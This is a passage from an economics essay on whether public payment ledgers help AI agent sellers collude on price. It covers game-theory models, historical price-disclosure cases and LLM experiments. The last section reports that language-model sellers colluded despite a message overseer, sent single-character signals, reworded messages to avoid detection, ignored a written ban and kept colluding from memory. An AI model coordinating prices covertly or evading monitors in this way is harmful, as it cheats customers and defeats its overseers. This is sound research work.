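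2. On a day with customers, A gets 40 + δV if it keeps its word, and 80 if it cheats.
3. A keeps its word if δV ≥ 40, which works out to δ ≥ 1/(2λ).

With a ledger, B can check whether anyone paid A. If nobody did, B knows that demand was weak and keeps its price the same. Collusion then continues after days without sales, so V = 40λ + δV, or V = 40λ/(1 − δ). The condition δV ≥ 40 now gives δ ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

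| Probability that customers come (λ) | Minimum δ without a ledger | Minimum δ with a ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | Collusion is impossible | 0.71 |

If customers come every day, the ledger makes no difference, because an empty day can only mean that A cheated. At λ = 0.4, collusion without a ledger would need a δ of 1.25, and δ can't exceed 1. Empty days are so common that the cartel can expect little future profit, so even a very patient seller would take the $80.

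These thresholds are a special case of the conditions in the 2017 draft by Cong and He, which allow for differences in quality and for price wars of any length T. A seller keeps its word under these conditions:

- Without a ledger: δλ(1 − δ^T)(M₁ − M₂) / (1 − λδ − (1 − λ)δ^(T+1)) ≥ M₃
- With a ledger: δλ(1 − δ^T)(M₁ − M₂) / (1 − δ) ≥ M₃

Here M₁ is a seller's average profit from collusion on a day with customers, M₂ is its average profit on such a day during a price war, and M₃ is the most it can gain by cheating. Setting M₁ and M₃ to $40, M₂ to zero and T to infinity gives the thresholds in the table. Cong and He kept the same model in the version published in 2019, where the minimum without a ledger is M₃ / (λ(M₁ + M₃ − M₂)), which again comes to 1/(2λ) with these values.

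A permanent price war is the strongest deterrent to cheating, but it is expensive for a cartel without a ledger. At λ = 0.6, the first empty day would start the war after two and a half days on average. The sellers could fight shorter wars instead. If δ is 0.9, the shortest war that still deters cheating lasts eight days, and collusion is then worth about $79 to each seller in today's money. With a ledger, it is worth $240 because no price war ever starts. Customers then never get to buy searches at cost, which they could do only during a price war.

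The ledger matters more as the number of sellers grows. Cong and He show that without a ledger, n sellers can't collude if λ, the chance that customers come on a given day, is below (n − 1)/n. Five sellers would therefore need customers to come on more than 80% of days. With a ledger, they could collude at any λ if they were patient enough.

In this model, sellers learn about demand by helping to verify deliveries, not by reading a public record. As VoxEU's *Blockchain smart contracts and information* explains, a seller that has to verify a delivery knows that customers came. That knowledge is enough to produce the model's whole effect on collusion. A seller on Base can see far more without verifying anything.

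### What a seller of agent services can see

The model assumes that the ledger resolves B's doubts. For real x402 sellers, this depends on what B can learn about prices, whether B knows where to look, and how fast B responds.

B can see A's prices best when each payment settles separately. Suppose A advertises a price of one cent but gives a large customer a 10% discount once that customer identifies itself. B would not find the discount by asking A's server for a quote, but the ledger would show the customer's payments of 9,000 units (0.9 cents). Stigler had this kind of secret price cut in mind, and B can detect it at the first sale. The Danish competition authority once made concrete customers' discounts public in a similar way.

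A still has ways to hide a price cut. It could refund a tenth of the price from an address B doesn't know, or keep charging one cent but send 20 results instead of 10. It could also sell another product for 0.9 cents from the same payee address and claim that the discounted payments were for that product. B might find this hard to disprove, because many catalogue listings share a payee address.

B doesn't need a ledger to detect a price cut that A offers everyone, because it can ask A's server for a quote every minute. The ledger helps B most when A charges customers different prices, and when B wants to know how much A is selling. So the gap between the thresholds with and without a ledger probably overstates the ledger's effect on sellers that post one price for all.

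B can get A's main address by asking for a quote. Measuring total demand is harder, because B would need a list of every seller of searches, including any second shop that A runs. B can instead follow the customers it lost. It has the addresses they paid from, so it can check whether they have stopped buying or now pay someone else. If they are paying a new address, B knows that it didn't lose them to a fall in demand, although the address could belong to A or to a newcomer. B learns little if the customers have changed wallets or started buying through a router.

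Fake customers can mislead colluders as well as auditors. Suppose A and B are colluding sellers, and A invents 10,000 buyers to climb a ranking on a day when neither has real customers. B sees A's sales on the ledger and has none of its own, so it may wrongly conclude that A broke their agreement and start a price war. This is a realistic possibility on x402, where most settlements stay within linked groups of wallets.

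Demand for agent services can also fall for reasons unrelated to a rival, such as the fee that the largest x402 facilitator introduced in January 2026. A seller that lost real customers the day the fee began could have seen from the ledger that other sellers had lost business too.

Speed is the least certain of these premises. Transfers appear within seconds, but B benefits only if its software reads them and changes its price in response. An agent could do both in under a minute, but a seller that keeps its price in a settings file might not change it for months.

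Even sellers that respond slowly to cheating may be able to sustain collusion, though. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) explain in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* that if interest is the only reason to prefer money now, δ is 1/(1 + i), where i is the interest rate for one period. At 5% a year, a rival's δ is about 0.9999 if the seller takes a day to respond and about 0.95 if it takes a year. With steady demand, two sellers need a δ of only 0.5 to collude. Impatience will therefore seldom stop them, unless they expect to close soon. Doubt about demand is the more serious obstacle, and the ledger is good at removing it.

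### Colluders can exchange their addresses

A and B can tell each other which addresses they use. Each can prove that it controls an address by signing a message with the secret key, which costs nothing. B can then follow A's sales, discounts and purchases as they happen. An auditor has to infer which addresses belong to A and B by clustering, which is prone to error. This is an example of what Schrepel calls the visibility and opacity effects.

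B has other advantages over an auditor. It knows roughly what a search costs to run and how many customers it has lost. It can also act on a suspicion, whereas an auditor who suspects collusion still has to persuade a court. If B thinks A has probably cheated, it can lower its price the next day, and at worst it starts an unnecessary price war.

But a signed message proves only that A controls the addresses on its list, not that the list is complete. If A plans to cheat, it will leave an address off, and B then has to search for that address much as an auditor would, with the same risk of error. So B has a large advantage over an auditor in tracking the business A openly does under the agreement, but a much smaller one in tracking the business A hides.

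Exchanging lists also requires communication, and an authority that found the messages would have good evidence of an agreement. Sellers that collude tacitly can't exchange lists, so they have to rely on the payee addresses that every server gives out, which an auditor can collect just as easily.

### Newcomers

Blockchains may also make markets more competitive. Catalini and Tucker (2018), in *Antitrust and Costless Verification*, present an optimistic view, in which blockchains support very efficient and competitive digital markets, and a pessimistic one, in which they help firms collude. Cong and He derive both outcomes from a single model.

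The competitive effect comes from smart contracts, which let unknown sellers earn trust. Suppose a search is worth two cents to customers, but they think there is only a 30% chance that a newcomer, C, will deliver. If they have to pay first, a search from C is worth 0.6 cents on average. They gain one cent by buying from A or B at the cartel's price, so C couldn't win them over even by charging nothing.

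A smart contract that pays C only on delivery solves this. A fraudulent seller has no reason to offer such a contract because it would never get paid, so the offer is evidence that C is genuine. C can then charge 0.9 cents and take customers from the cartel.

An ordinary x402 payment doesn't depend on delivery, so x402 has the public record that helps colluders but lacks the conditional payment that helps newcomers. This could change, since some agents pay through escrow and A402 would tie payment to delivery. The problem is also smaller for one-cent searches than for the international shipments that Cong and He discuss, because a customer can find out whether C delivers by risking one cent.

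C may also join the cartel. With three equal sellers and a ledger, collusion needs δ ≥ 2/(2 + λ). At λ = 0.4 this is 0.83, compared with 0.71 for two sellers. C's entry makes collusion harder, but without a ledger A and B couldn't have colluded at all. Cong and He therefore conclude that a blockchain can leave customers worse off even when it brings in new sellers. Customers may now be served by the best of the three sellers, but if the sellers choose the most profitable arrangement for themselves, they keep the whole benefit.

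Customers can use the ledger too. Overgaard and Møllgaard argue that transparency tends to help competition when buyers get the information and collusion when rivals get it, so authorities should ask who receives the information. That advice works for a trade association's newsletter, which can be sent to only one group, but on a public ledger both groups see the same entries. Buyers' agents also gain less from the ledger than rivals do, because they can already compare sellers by asking for quotes.

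### Cartels that do better in the dark

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) show in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that a cartel can sometimes earn higher profits when its members can't observe one another's business. A member that sees its rivals' sales can also work out when cheating would be most profitable.

Suppose, for example, that A and B have divided the market, and each sells only to its own customers. Quiet and busy weeks are equally common, and B's customers bring in $20 a day in quiet weeks and $140 in busy ones. A could undercut B and take a day's profit. B would notice at once, because it normally has customers every day, and its retaliation would cost A $100 in future profits.

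Without a ledger, A doesn't know whether B is having a busy week. Taking B's customers would bring in $80 on average, which is less than the $100 it would cost, so A doesn't try. With a ledger, A can look at yesterday's payments to B and wait for a busy week, when taking them would bring in $140. To prevent this, the sellers might have to lower their prices in busy weeks, and the cartel would earn less than it did without the ledger.

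The two theories differ because they make different assumptions about what colluders know. In Cong and He's market, a seller can't tell from its own sales whether its partner has cheated, so more information makes punishment more accurate. In the divided market, B can already tell from its own sales that A has cheated, so the ledger doesn't help B catch A and only helps A choose when to cheat.

Sellers who compete for the same customers are the most likely to benefit from a public ledger, while sellers who have divided up their customers might prefer to settle in private. The busiest x402 sellers on Base typically share no paying addresses. A divided market would produce this pattern, but so would sellers offering unrelated services.

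### A regulator's node and a ban on sellers as record-keepers

Cong and He suggest several ways to keep the benefits of a blockchain without the collusion. One is the regulator's node, which would let an authority run statistical tests on transactions and prices in real time, with no risk that someone has altered the records.

On Base, a regulator can see what sellers see without running a node, but the information is less useful to it. B uses the ledger to check whether A has broken their agreement, while the regulator has to find out whether an agreement exists. If the ledger works as Cong and He describe, A and B will charge one cent every day and never have a price war, so the regulator won't see the sudden switches between high prices and price wars that it could otherwise have looked for.

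Cong and He propose that the regulator check whether customers are buying from the best seller. This would catch a cartel that divides customers among its members regardless of quality, but not one that sends them all to its best member at an inflated price. The regulator would also need to know how good each search service is, which it can't learn from payments.

Another proposal is to keep sellers out of record-keeping, since in the model they learn about demand only through requests to verify deliveries. But the ban would have to be almost total. If customers make 10,000 purchases in a day, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to B for verification, the chance that B hears about none of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Cong and He also acknowledge that sellers in the same industry are often the best qualified to verify a delivery.

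A ban on firms helping to keep the ledger could work on a private blockchain that shows each firm only its own transactions. It would do nothing on Base, where x402 sellers can read the ledger without helping to keep it.

Cong and He also hope that competition between blockchains will limit collusion, because customers would leave a blockchain on which sellers collude. They expect sellers to find it harder to collude across blockchains, partly because information doesn't pass from one blockchain to another. This reasoning again fits private blockchains better, because a seller can watch any number of public ones at once, and the same two sellers may accept payments on all of them.

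### Publishing the record late

An authority might delay publication so that colluders learn about a price cut too late to punish it. Public blockchains make this difficult because the computers that maintain them need to check each transfer before they accept it. The operator would have to encrypt or batch the payments first. The authority would also need to work out how long the delay must be to prevent punishment.

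Suppose A and B now have customers every day, and B can learn about a price cut only from the ledger, which appears d days late. If A cheats, it makes $80 a day for d + 1 days and nothing once the price war starts. If it keeps its word, it makes $40 a day forever.

- Value of cheating: 80(1 − δ^(d+1)) / (1 − δ)
- Value of keeping its word: 40 / (1 − δ)

A keeps to the agreement as long as δ^(d+1) ≥ 1/2. The delay therefore breaks the cartel only if a dollar received d+1 periods from now is worth less than half a dollar today.

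| Daily discount factor | Approximate delay needed to break the cartel |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 days |
| 0.99 | 69 days |
| 0.999 | 693 days, or almost 2 years |
| 0.9999 | 6,900 days, or 19 years |

If sellers discount the future only because of interest, at 5% a year, the delay would have to be about 14 years, and no authority is likely to keep market data secret for that long. Ten weeks would be enough if δ were 0.99, which could describe a seller that sees a 1% chance each day of going out of business. Some agent services may well be that short-lived.

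A delay would be more effective with more sellers, because each would have a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating. With five sellers, the condition becomes δ^(d+1) ≥ 4/5. A delay of about 22 days would then break the cartel if δ is 0.99, compared with about four and a half years at 5% annual interest.

Even these figures overstate the remedy's effect, because they assume that B doesn't notice losing customers. With steady demand, it would notice on the first day. A could avoid this by taking only a few customers at a time, but then it would gain less from cheating. B could also check for cheating by continuing to ask A for quotes, which a delay on the ledger wouldn't affect.

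Delay would also make researchers and cheated customers wait as long as the colluders to see the payments. An authority could avoid the wait by using a node that shows it the payments immediately, but everyone else would have to rely on that authority to check them.

Publishing only totals is a milder version of the same idea. Overgaard and Møllgaard think industry totals are enough for firms to compare their performance with the average, and carry less risk of collusion than data on individual firms. That is generally right, but not when there are only two sellers, because B can subtract its own sales from the total to get A's. With more sellers, B couldn't tell who had cheated, but it would still know that customers had come and bought elsewhere. Cong and He's colluders need to know only that before they start a price war.

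x402 sellers can already delay the record themselves by settling in batches, which also hides the price per search. A cartel that relies on the ledger would therefore want its members to settle every payment separately, and it might treat a switch to batches as a sign of cheating.

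## What happened in markets where prices or bids were made public

Governments have several times made sellers publish their prices, usually to help customers shop around. Economists who studied these markets found that prices rose in some of them.

### Concrete in Denmark

In the early 1990s, Denmark's two largest makers of ready-mixed concrete had almost identical list prices, but sellers gave customers confidential discounts that averaged 25% to 31%. The competition authority thought builders would bargain harder if they knew about the discounts, so in October 1993 it decided to publish what individual firms actually charged. Prices then rose by 15% to 20% within a year, as Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997).

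The authority collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. About once a quarter, and typically three months late, it published each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices. Average concrete prices rose by 19% from January to October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9% over the first three quarters of that year.

The clearest evidence comes from Aarhus, where four of the plants had most of the local market. The authority published the January prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. Between April and July, the four plants' prices rose by 20% to 25%, and they stayed near that level. The variation of the plants' prices around their mean fell from up to 30% early on to between 2% and 4% by the end, and the largest discounts disappeared.

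Construction was recovering from a recession in 1994, so Albaek and colleagues checked whether demand had outgrown the plants' capacity. Concrete production rose by almost 20% that year but was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, Denmark had produced over 50% more concrete than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity. As far as the researchers could tell, production capacity had not shrunk much since. Costs didn't explain the price rise either, because wages and energy prices barely moved and cement became cheaper.

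The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. It has no prices from before January 1994 or from other regions, and the authority refused to share its earlier data. The January prices may have been unusually low, perhaps because of a price war during the recession. Prices rose much less around Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. Publication would explain this pattern, but so would a price war confined to Aarhus. The case is therefore good evidence that publication raised prices, but it does not prove it.

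Sellers would have struggled to produce such a record themselves, because a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its trade association. The authority took its figures from invoices. A public ledger similarly records payments whether or not the sellers are honest.

The authority stopped publishing prices for concrete in 1996. It acknowledged that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

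### Fuel in Chile and Germany

Chile and Germany both made fuel stations publish their prices online, with opposite results.

| | Chile | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Start | March to July 2012, region by region | September 2013, nationwide |
| How drivers saw the prices | A government website and an app | Many private apps and websites |
| Comparison group | Stations in regions that joined later | Stations in France |
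| Main result | Margins rose by about 9% | Petrol prices fell by 2.7% and diesel prices by 1.8% |

Chilean fuel stations had to update a public price website within 15 minutes of changing a price at the pump. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, found that this disclosure raised margins, measured as the retail price minus taxes and the wholesale price. The increase remained between 8% and 11% whichever city Luco left out of the analysis. It was similar across brands, and neither a merger nor shared ownership of stations explained it. The whole country had joined by July 2012, so there was a comparison group for only a few months, but the estimated increase was still 8.9% when Luco used data only through August 2012.

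Margins rose by about 12% in the poorest areas and fell by about 4% in the richest. Luco attributes the difference to how much drivers searched for prices, measured by the locations of searches in a smartphone app. More searching went with higher margins where people searched little, and with lower margins where they searched a lot. This is only a correlation. The app's records also don't distinguish drivers from station managers checking on their rivals, which might be why margins rose with searching in areas where there was little of it.

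The German result comes from *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023). It is a percentage of the full pump price, most of which is tax and crude oil, so it looks small next to Chile's 9%. Margins fell by about three cents a litre for petrol and two for diesel, from an average of about 11 cents. A simpler comparison without France gave a fall of one to two cents.

The German prices from before the change came from drivers' reports to an app, so the prices may not have been typical. Montag and colleagues argue that any stations reporting their own prices would have done so mostly when those prices were low, which would make the fall look smaller than it was. They got similar results when they compared official average prices in Germany with those in the rest of the European Union.

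The big fuel companies in Germany already required their stations to check local rivals' prices several times a day, so sellers had little to learn from the new data and disclosure mostly informed drivers. According to Montag, app developers could also get the data more easily in Germany than in Chile. Within a year, 44 websites and app developers were passing it on.

Other evidence suggests the benefit came through buyers. Diesel prices fell less than petrol prices, and diesel drivers, who cover about twice the distance of petrol drivers, already paid more attention to prices. When a Munich radio station began announcing the cheapest places to fill up, prices in its area fell by a further 0.2% for petrol and 0.5% for diesel. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, add that disclosure works better where there are many sellers.

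Judging from the two studies, disclosure seems to help customers when they learn more from it than sellers do, but Chile and Germany differ in many other ways that might explain the results. *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) also found that disclosure lowered German prices, by two to three cents a litre. It found no notable change in France, and in Austria some transparency measures raised prices.

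Taking information away from sellers can also weaken competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found this in a fuel market where an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from detailed data on its rivals' prices. They argue that the firm became committed to its own prices because it could no longer respond closely to its rivals' prices.

### Airline fares that nobody had paid yet

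Competitors can also use published prices to send each other messages. In 1992, the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected the airlines' fares and distributed them to the whole industry. According to the government, an airline would announce a fare increase that would take effect a few weeks later, wait to see whether its rivals announced the same increase, and postpone or withdraw it if they didn't. It could also attach matching codes to fares on two routes to suggest that it would stop discounting on one if a rival stopped on the other.

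The airlines settled, and the court orders barred them from announcing most fare increases in advance but still let them change current fares.

Overgaard and Møllgaard suggest asking whether a firm can retract the information it shares, and whether the information commits the firm to its customers. An airline could withdraw a future fare before anyone bought a ticket, so it risked little by proposing one. A payment on a ledger moves real money, and the payer can't take it back. Among agents, the closest equivalent to a proposed fare is a quote. A seller could quote two cents for an hour, then return to one cent if its rivals didn't raise their prices too. If nobody bought at two cents, the ledger would have no record of the quote.

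### Spectrum bids with a market number at the end

From August 1996 to January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States, auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services. After each round, bidders could see every bid and who had made it. They could bid any whole number of dollars above the minimum, so they could choose the last three digits of a large bid at almost no cost. Each of the 493 local markets had a number, and some bidders used a market's number as the final digits of their bids.

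*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between USWest and McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). McLeod also had the highest bids on the Iowa markets of Waterloo ($287,000) and Marshalltown ($56,000).

| Round | Bidder | Licence | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | USWest | Rochester | $875,000 |
| 59 | USWest | Waterloo | $313,378 |
| 60 | McLeod | Waterloo | $345,000 |
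| 62 | McLeod | Rochester | $963,000 |
| 64 | USWest | Marshalltown | $62,378 |
| 64 | USWest | Rochester | $1,059,000 |
| 65 | McLeod | Marshalltown | $69,000 |

McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before to retake Waterloo, and USWest had used the "378" in its bid to signal that this was punishment for bidding on Rochester. McLeod bid on Rochester once more, USWest punished it again in Marshalltown, and USWest won Rochester.

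Cramton and Schwartz searched the auction's 23,157 bids and found 37 episodes of this kind of retaliation, with or without a code. Six of the 153 bidders used these tactics regularly. They won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population, and paid $2.50 per person covered on two of the three frequency blocks, where other bidders paid $4.34.

It is harder to say how much of that difference the signals caused. Licences won after a successful signal were not noticeably cheaper than Cramton and Schwartz's model predicted. They argue that bidders signalled where competition was strongest, and that the threat of retaliation could have lowered prices on other licences too. That is plausible, but the six bidders may also have differed from the rest in ways the model didn't capture. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence of signalling circumstantial.

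The codes may have mattered less than the punishment. By the researchers' count, retaliation succeeded in 12 of 23 episodes with a code and 7 of 14 without one. These rates are almost the same, though the sample is small.

Bidders used codes mainly to remove doubt about why they were bidding. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.* (1998) explains that a bidder might bid on a rival's licence because it wanted the licence, hoped to raise the rival's costs or needed to stay eligible for later rounds. Ending the bid with a market's number made the purpose clear to the rival and also gave investigators better evidence. Investigators still needed context, because almost half of all three-digit endings match some market's number and a match could be a coincidence.

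A transfer on a public ledger could carry a signal in the same way, because the payer chooses the exact amount and anyone can read its last digits.

### What the authorities changed

In November 1998 the government sued three bidders, alleging that they had used coded bids to reach agreements with rivals and that this had reduced what it received for licences in Indianapolis, Toledo and Lubbock (*Justice Department Sues Three Firms over FCC Auction Practices*, 1998). The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing. The proposed judgments banned them for ten years from putting information that identifies a licence into a bid.

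The FCC also changed its auction rules, as Bajari and Yeo (2008) explain in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*. It replaced typed bids with a short menu, often of nine amounts, so bidders could no longer choose the last digits. It also limited how often they could withdraw bids.

Bidders could still retaliate without codes. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless bid on a Hawaii licence for which T-Mobile had long been the highest bidder. T-Mobile immediately bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was the highest bidder and T-Mobile had never bid before. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

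In its 2008 auction, the FCC went further and hid the bidders' identities until the end. Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions and concluded that the rule changes limited tacit collusion. They acknowledge that the licences and the industry also changed between auctions, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### How agent payments compare

In the Danish and fuel markets, sellers knew whose prices they were reading. On a ledger they see addresses, which give less protection than the FCC's anonymous auction because sellers' payee addresses are easy to get, and seller B can punish seller A for a price cut without knowing A's legal name. Buyers are more like the anonymous bidders, since their addresses are harder to identify.

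The Danish and fuel schemes published only prices, and the Danish prices were for two defined grades of concrete. A ledger doesn't show what each payment bought, but it can show how much each seller sells.

The Danish concrete firms are the better guide if the agents' sellers give some customers private discounts, since the ledger could expose those discounts to rivals. If the sellers charge everyone the advertised price, they are more like the German fuel stations, which already knew their rivals' prices.

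Agents can react much faster than people, but disclosure can raise prices without fast reactions. The Danish prices rose even though the published figures were typically three months old, and in Chile, 89% of stations changed their prices only once a week.

Limiting how often sellers can raise prices may not help customers either. German petrol stations changed prices more than 20 times a day before April 2026, when a new rule limited them to one increase a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that petrol margins then rose by five to six cents a litre, with no significant change for diesel. The study compared only a few weeks before and after the rule, during an energy crisis, so the rule may not have caused the whole increase.

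The speed at which sellers learn to coordinate could matter more. Luco cites research on Perth, Australia, where fuel stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities. The stations took twelve years to learn how to run an effective cartel using the system. AI agents might learn much faster, which experiments could test.

Buyers' agents can also read the ledger, and the Chilean results suggest that this could protect buyers if enough agents did so. But an agent that already compares quotes before each purchase has less to gain, like Germany's diesel drivers, and an agent whose developer has fixed its supplier in advance will ignore both the quotes and the ledger. The ledger would help a buyer mainly by revealing the discounts other customers get, so that its agent could demand the same. Danish builders could also use published prices this way, but they ended up paying more.

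## Whether AI agents collude less when they are watched

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that two simple pricing algorithms, each learning by trial and error to maximize its own profit, ended up charging well above the competitive price without communicating. Language models have since done the same. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient models priced about 22% above the competitive benchmark.

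Learning algorithms can collude without a clear view of each other. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that Calvano and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2021 among algorithms that chose how much to produce while demand varied at random. In that setting, as in Green and Porter's cartel, a low price could mean either weak demand or cheating. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) also describes the original finding as robust to imperfect monitoring. So these algorithms can collude without a public ledger, though a ledger might still make collusion easier.

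A ledger could affect sellers A and B in three ways. They might fear a penalty if an auditor finds their side payments. They might collude less just because they know that someone can read the record. Or they might collude more easily, because each can see the other's sales. No published experiment appears to have let AI agents read a shared payment ledger, so the evidence on all three effects comes from other kinds of oversight.

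### An overseer for the sellers' messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer. The agents posted bids and asks for 30 rounds and traded at the midpoint when a bid met an ask. Sellers could also send one another a message each round.

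In the watched version, the researchers told the sellers that a new system monitored their messages and that colluders would lose their trading licences. Another model scored the messages each round from 1 (no collusion) to 4. The first score of 4 triggered a second warning and limited every seller to five characters per message for the rest of the session.

| Condition | Average trade price | 95% confidence interval |
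|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure for profit | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 |

The overseer lowered the average price by $4.28, but it combined a warning, a threat and a limit on messages, and the limit could explain most of the drop. Sellers who couldn't send messages at all traded at $87.71, with a confidence interval that overlaps the one for watched sellers. The watched sellers began by openly discussing their pricing plans, despite the warning, and coordinated less only after the overseer cut their messages short. Even then, some sent single characters such as "~" and "↓", apparently to suggest holding or lowering the price.

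Knowing about the overseer did affect what some sellers wrote. One planned a message that would seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Such a change in wording might only make collusion harder to find.

When a fictional chief executive pressed sellers for profit by threatening to decommission those with poor margins, the overseer's effect disappeared. An operator who tells an agent to protect its margins above all else may therefore undo any effect of an auditor's warning.

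The experiment doesn't test whether seeing each other's activity helps colluders, because sellers could see recent bids, asks and trades in every condition. The price level is also weak evidence of collusion. With five buyers and five sellers who each trade one lot, any price between $80 and $100 would clear the market, though Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price. They also had a model rate the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination, and those ratings were lower with the overseer too.

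### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban on collusion with rules that had consequences. Two firms, each run by a language model, decided every round how much of two products to make. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival, so they could collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other. The researchers rated every run from 0 to 4 (severe collusion), according to how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level.

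The experiment used six pairings of models, three with the same model on both sides and three with different models, and each pairing ran 15 times per condition.

| Condition (90 runs each) | Severe collusion | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforced public rules | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written ban comes close to testing whether agents behave better when they know they may be watched, because it both prohibited collusion and told the firms that their decisions "may be monitored for anticompetitive patterns". It had no reliable effect. Severe cases fell from 45 to 40, which could easily be chance, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

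Under the enforced rules, a program checked the firms' output for patterns such as lasting specialisation. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could suspend it from the market. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. The firms seem to have learned to avoid collusion from the penalties they received, the first of which took effect around the fifth round on average. Fines were too frequent for fear of a first penalty to have been the main deterrent.

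The enforced rules changed visibility and penalties together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either. Every round, each firm read a notice giving its own status, any fines, and whether its rival was under review or paying penalties. The notice also advised firms to diversify across products, which is nearly an instruction to stop dividing the market. The weak result for the written ban suggests that a general warning of monitoring has little effect, but a notice that describes a firm's own conduct might have more.

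Another problem is that the program fined the same patterns that the ratings measured, so firms could have improved their ratings while still restricting output in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may encourage gaming. The firms' total profits did fall by 16%, but the fines could account for some of that.

### Bans without penalties, and penalties without explanations

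In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 agents setting prices in a market much like Calvano's tended to collude even when their prompts told them not to. This agrees with the result for the written ban.

The test of the written ban may still understate the effect of observation. The prompt mentioned monitoring in only one sentence, and an agent might not have believed it. Firms in the condition without rules might also have suspected a test, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite evidence that models can act differently when they infer that someone is testing them.

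Cahyono (2026, *Sticky Collusion*) tested what ends collusion once it has formed, using a work-checking task instead of a market. Two agents each tested a piece of code, then had to accept or reject the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only after seeing the other's complete log, but the logs ran to thousands of characters and each message could hold only 200. Obeying the rules therefore meant rejecting everything, while a correct verdict earned 10 points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted anyway.

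Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed from it under different conditions. Cahyono used 15 pairs for each of three models.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
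| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two penalty conditions come closer than the market experiments to separating the effect of a penalty from the effect of knowing one has been caught. The penalty cancelled the reward for a correct acceptance, but without an explanation it had no significant effect on any of the models. Adding an audit message that named the violation made a large difference for GPT-6-Luna and a small one for the others. Since no pair received the message without the penalty, it's unclear whether the message would have worked alone, but a penalty is unlikely to deter agents that don't know what it is for.

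The agents also kept colluding after the reward for it ended, because they retained the habit in memory. Replacing one agent did not reliably stop the collusion. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one experienced colluder, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. Operators who want to stop their agents from colluding may therefore have to erase the agents' memory as well as remove the incentive.

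It is debatable whether this behaviour counts as collusion, because the rule was impossible to satisfy and accepting a sensible summary was a reasonable workaround. When Cahyono lifted the character limit and planted faulty work, the former colluders read the full logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Cahyono also tried the experiment in two markets, but new agents there didn't start out competing, so Cahyono couldn't tell persistent collusion from ordinary behaviour. Whether price collusion is equally persistent remains untested.

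### Do the agents punish cheating?

If two agents don't punish each other's price cuts, a ledger that reveals those cuts won't help them collude. Calvano and colleagues thought their algorithms did punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of similar algorithms and saw the same pattern, with the rival cutting its price in 1,013 of them. But when they forced an algorithm to raise its price instead, the rival still cut its own in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices would have returned to the same level or cycle from any starting point, so the return to high prices is not evidence that the algorithms were enforcing them.

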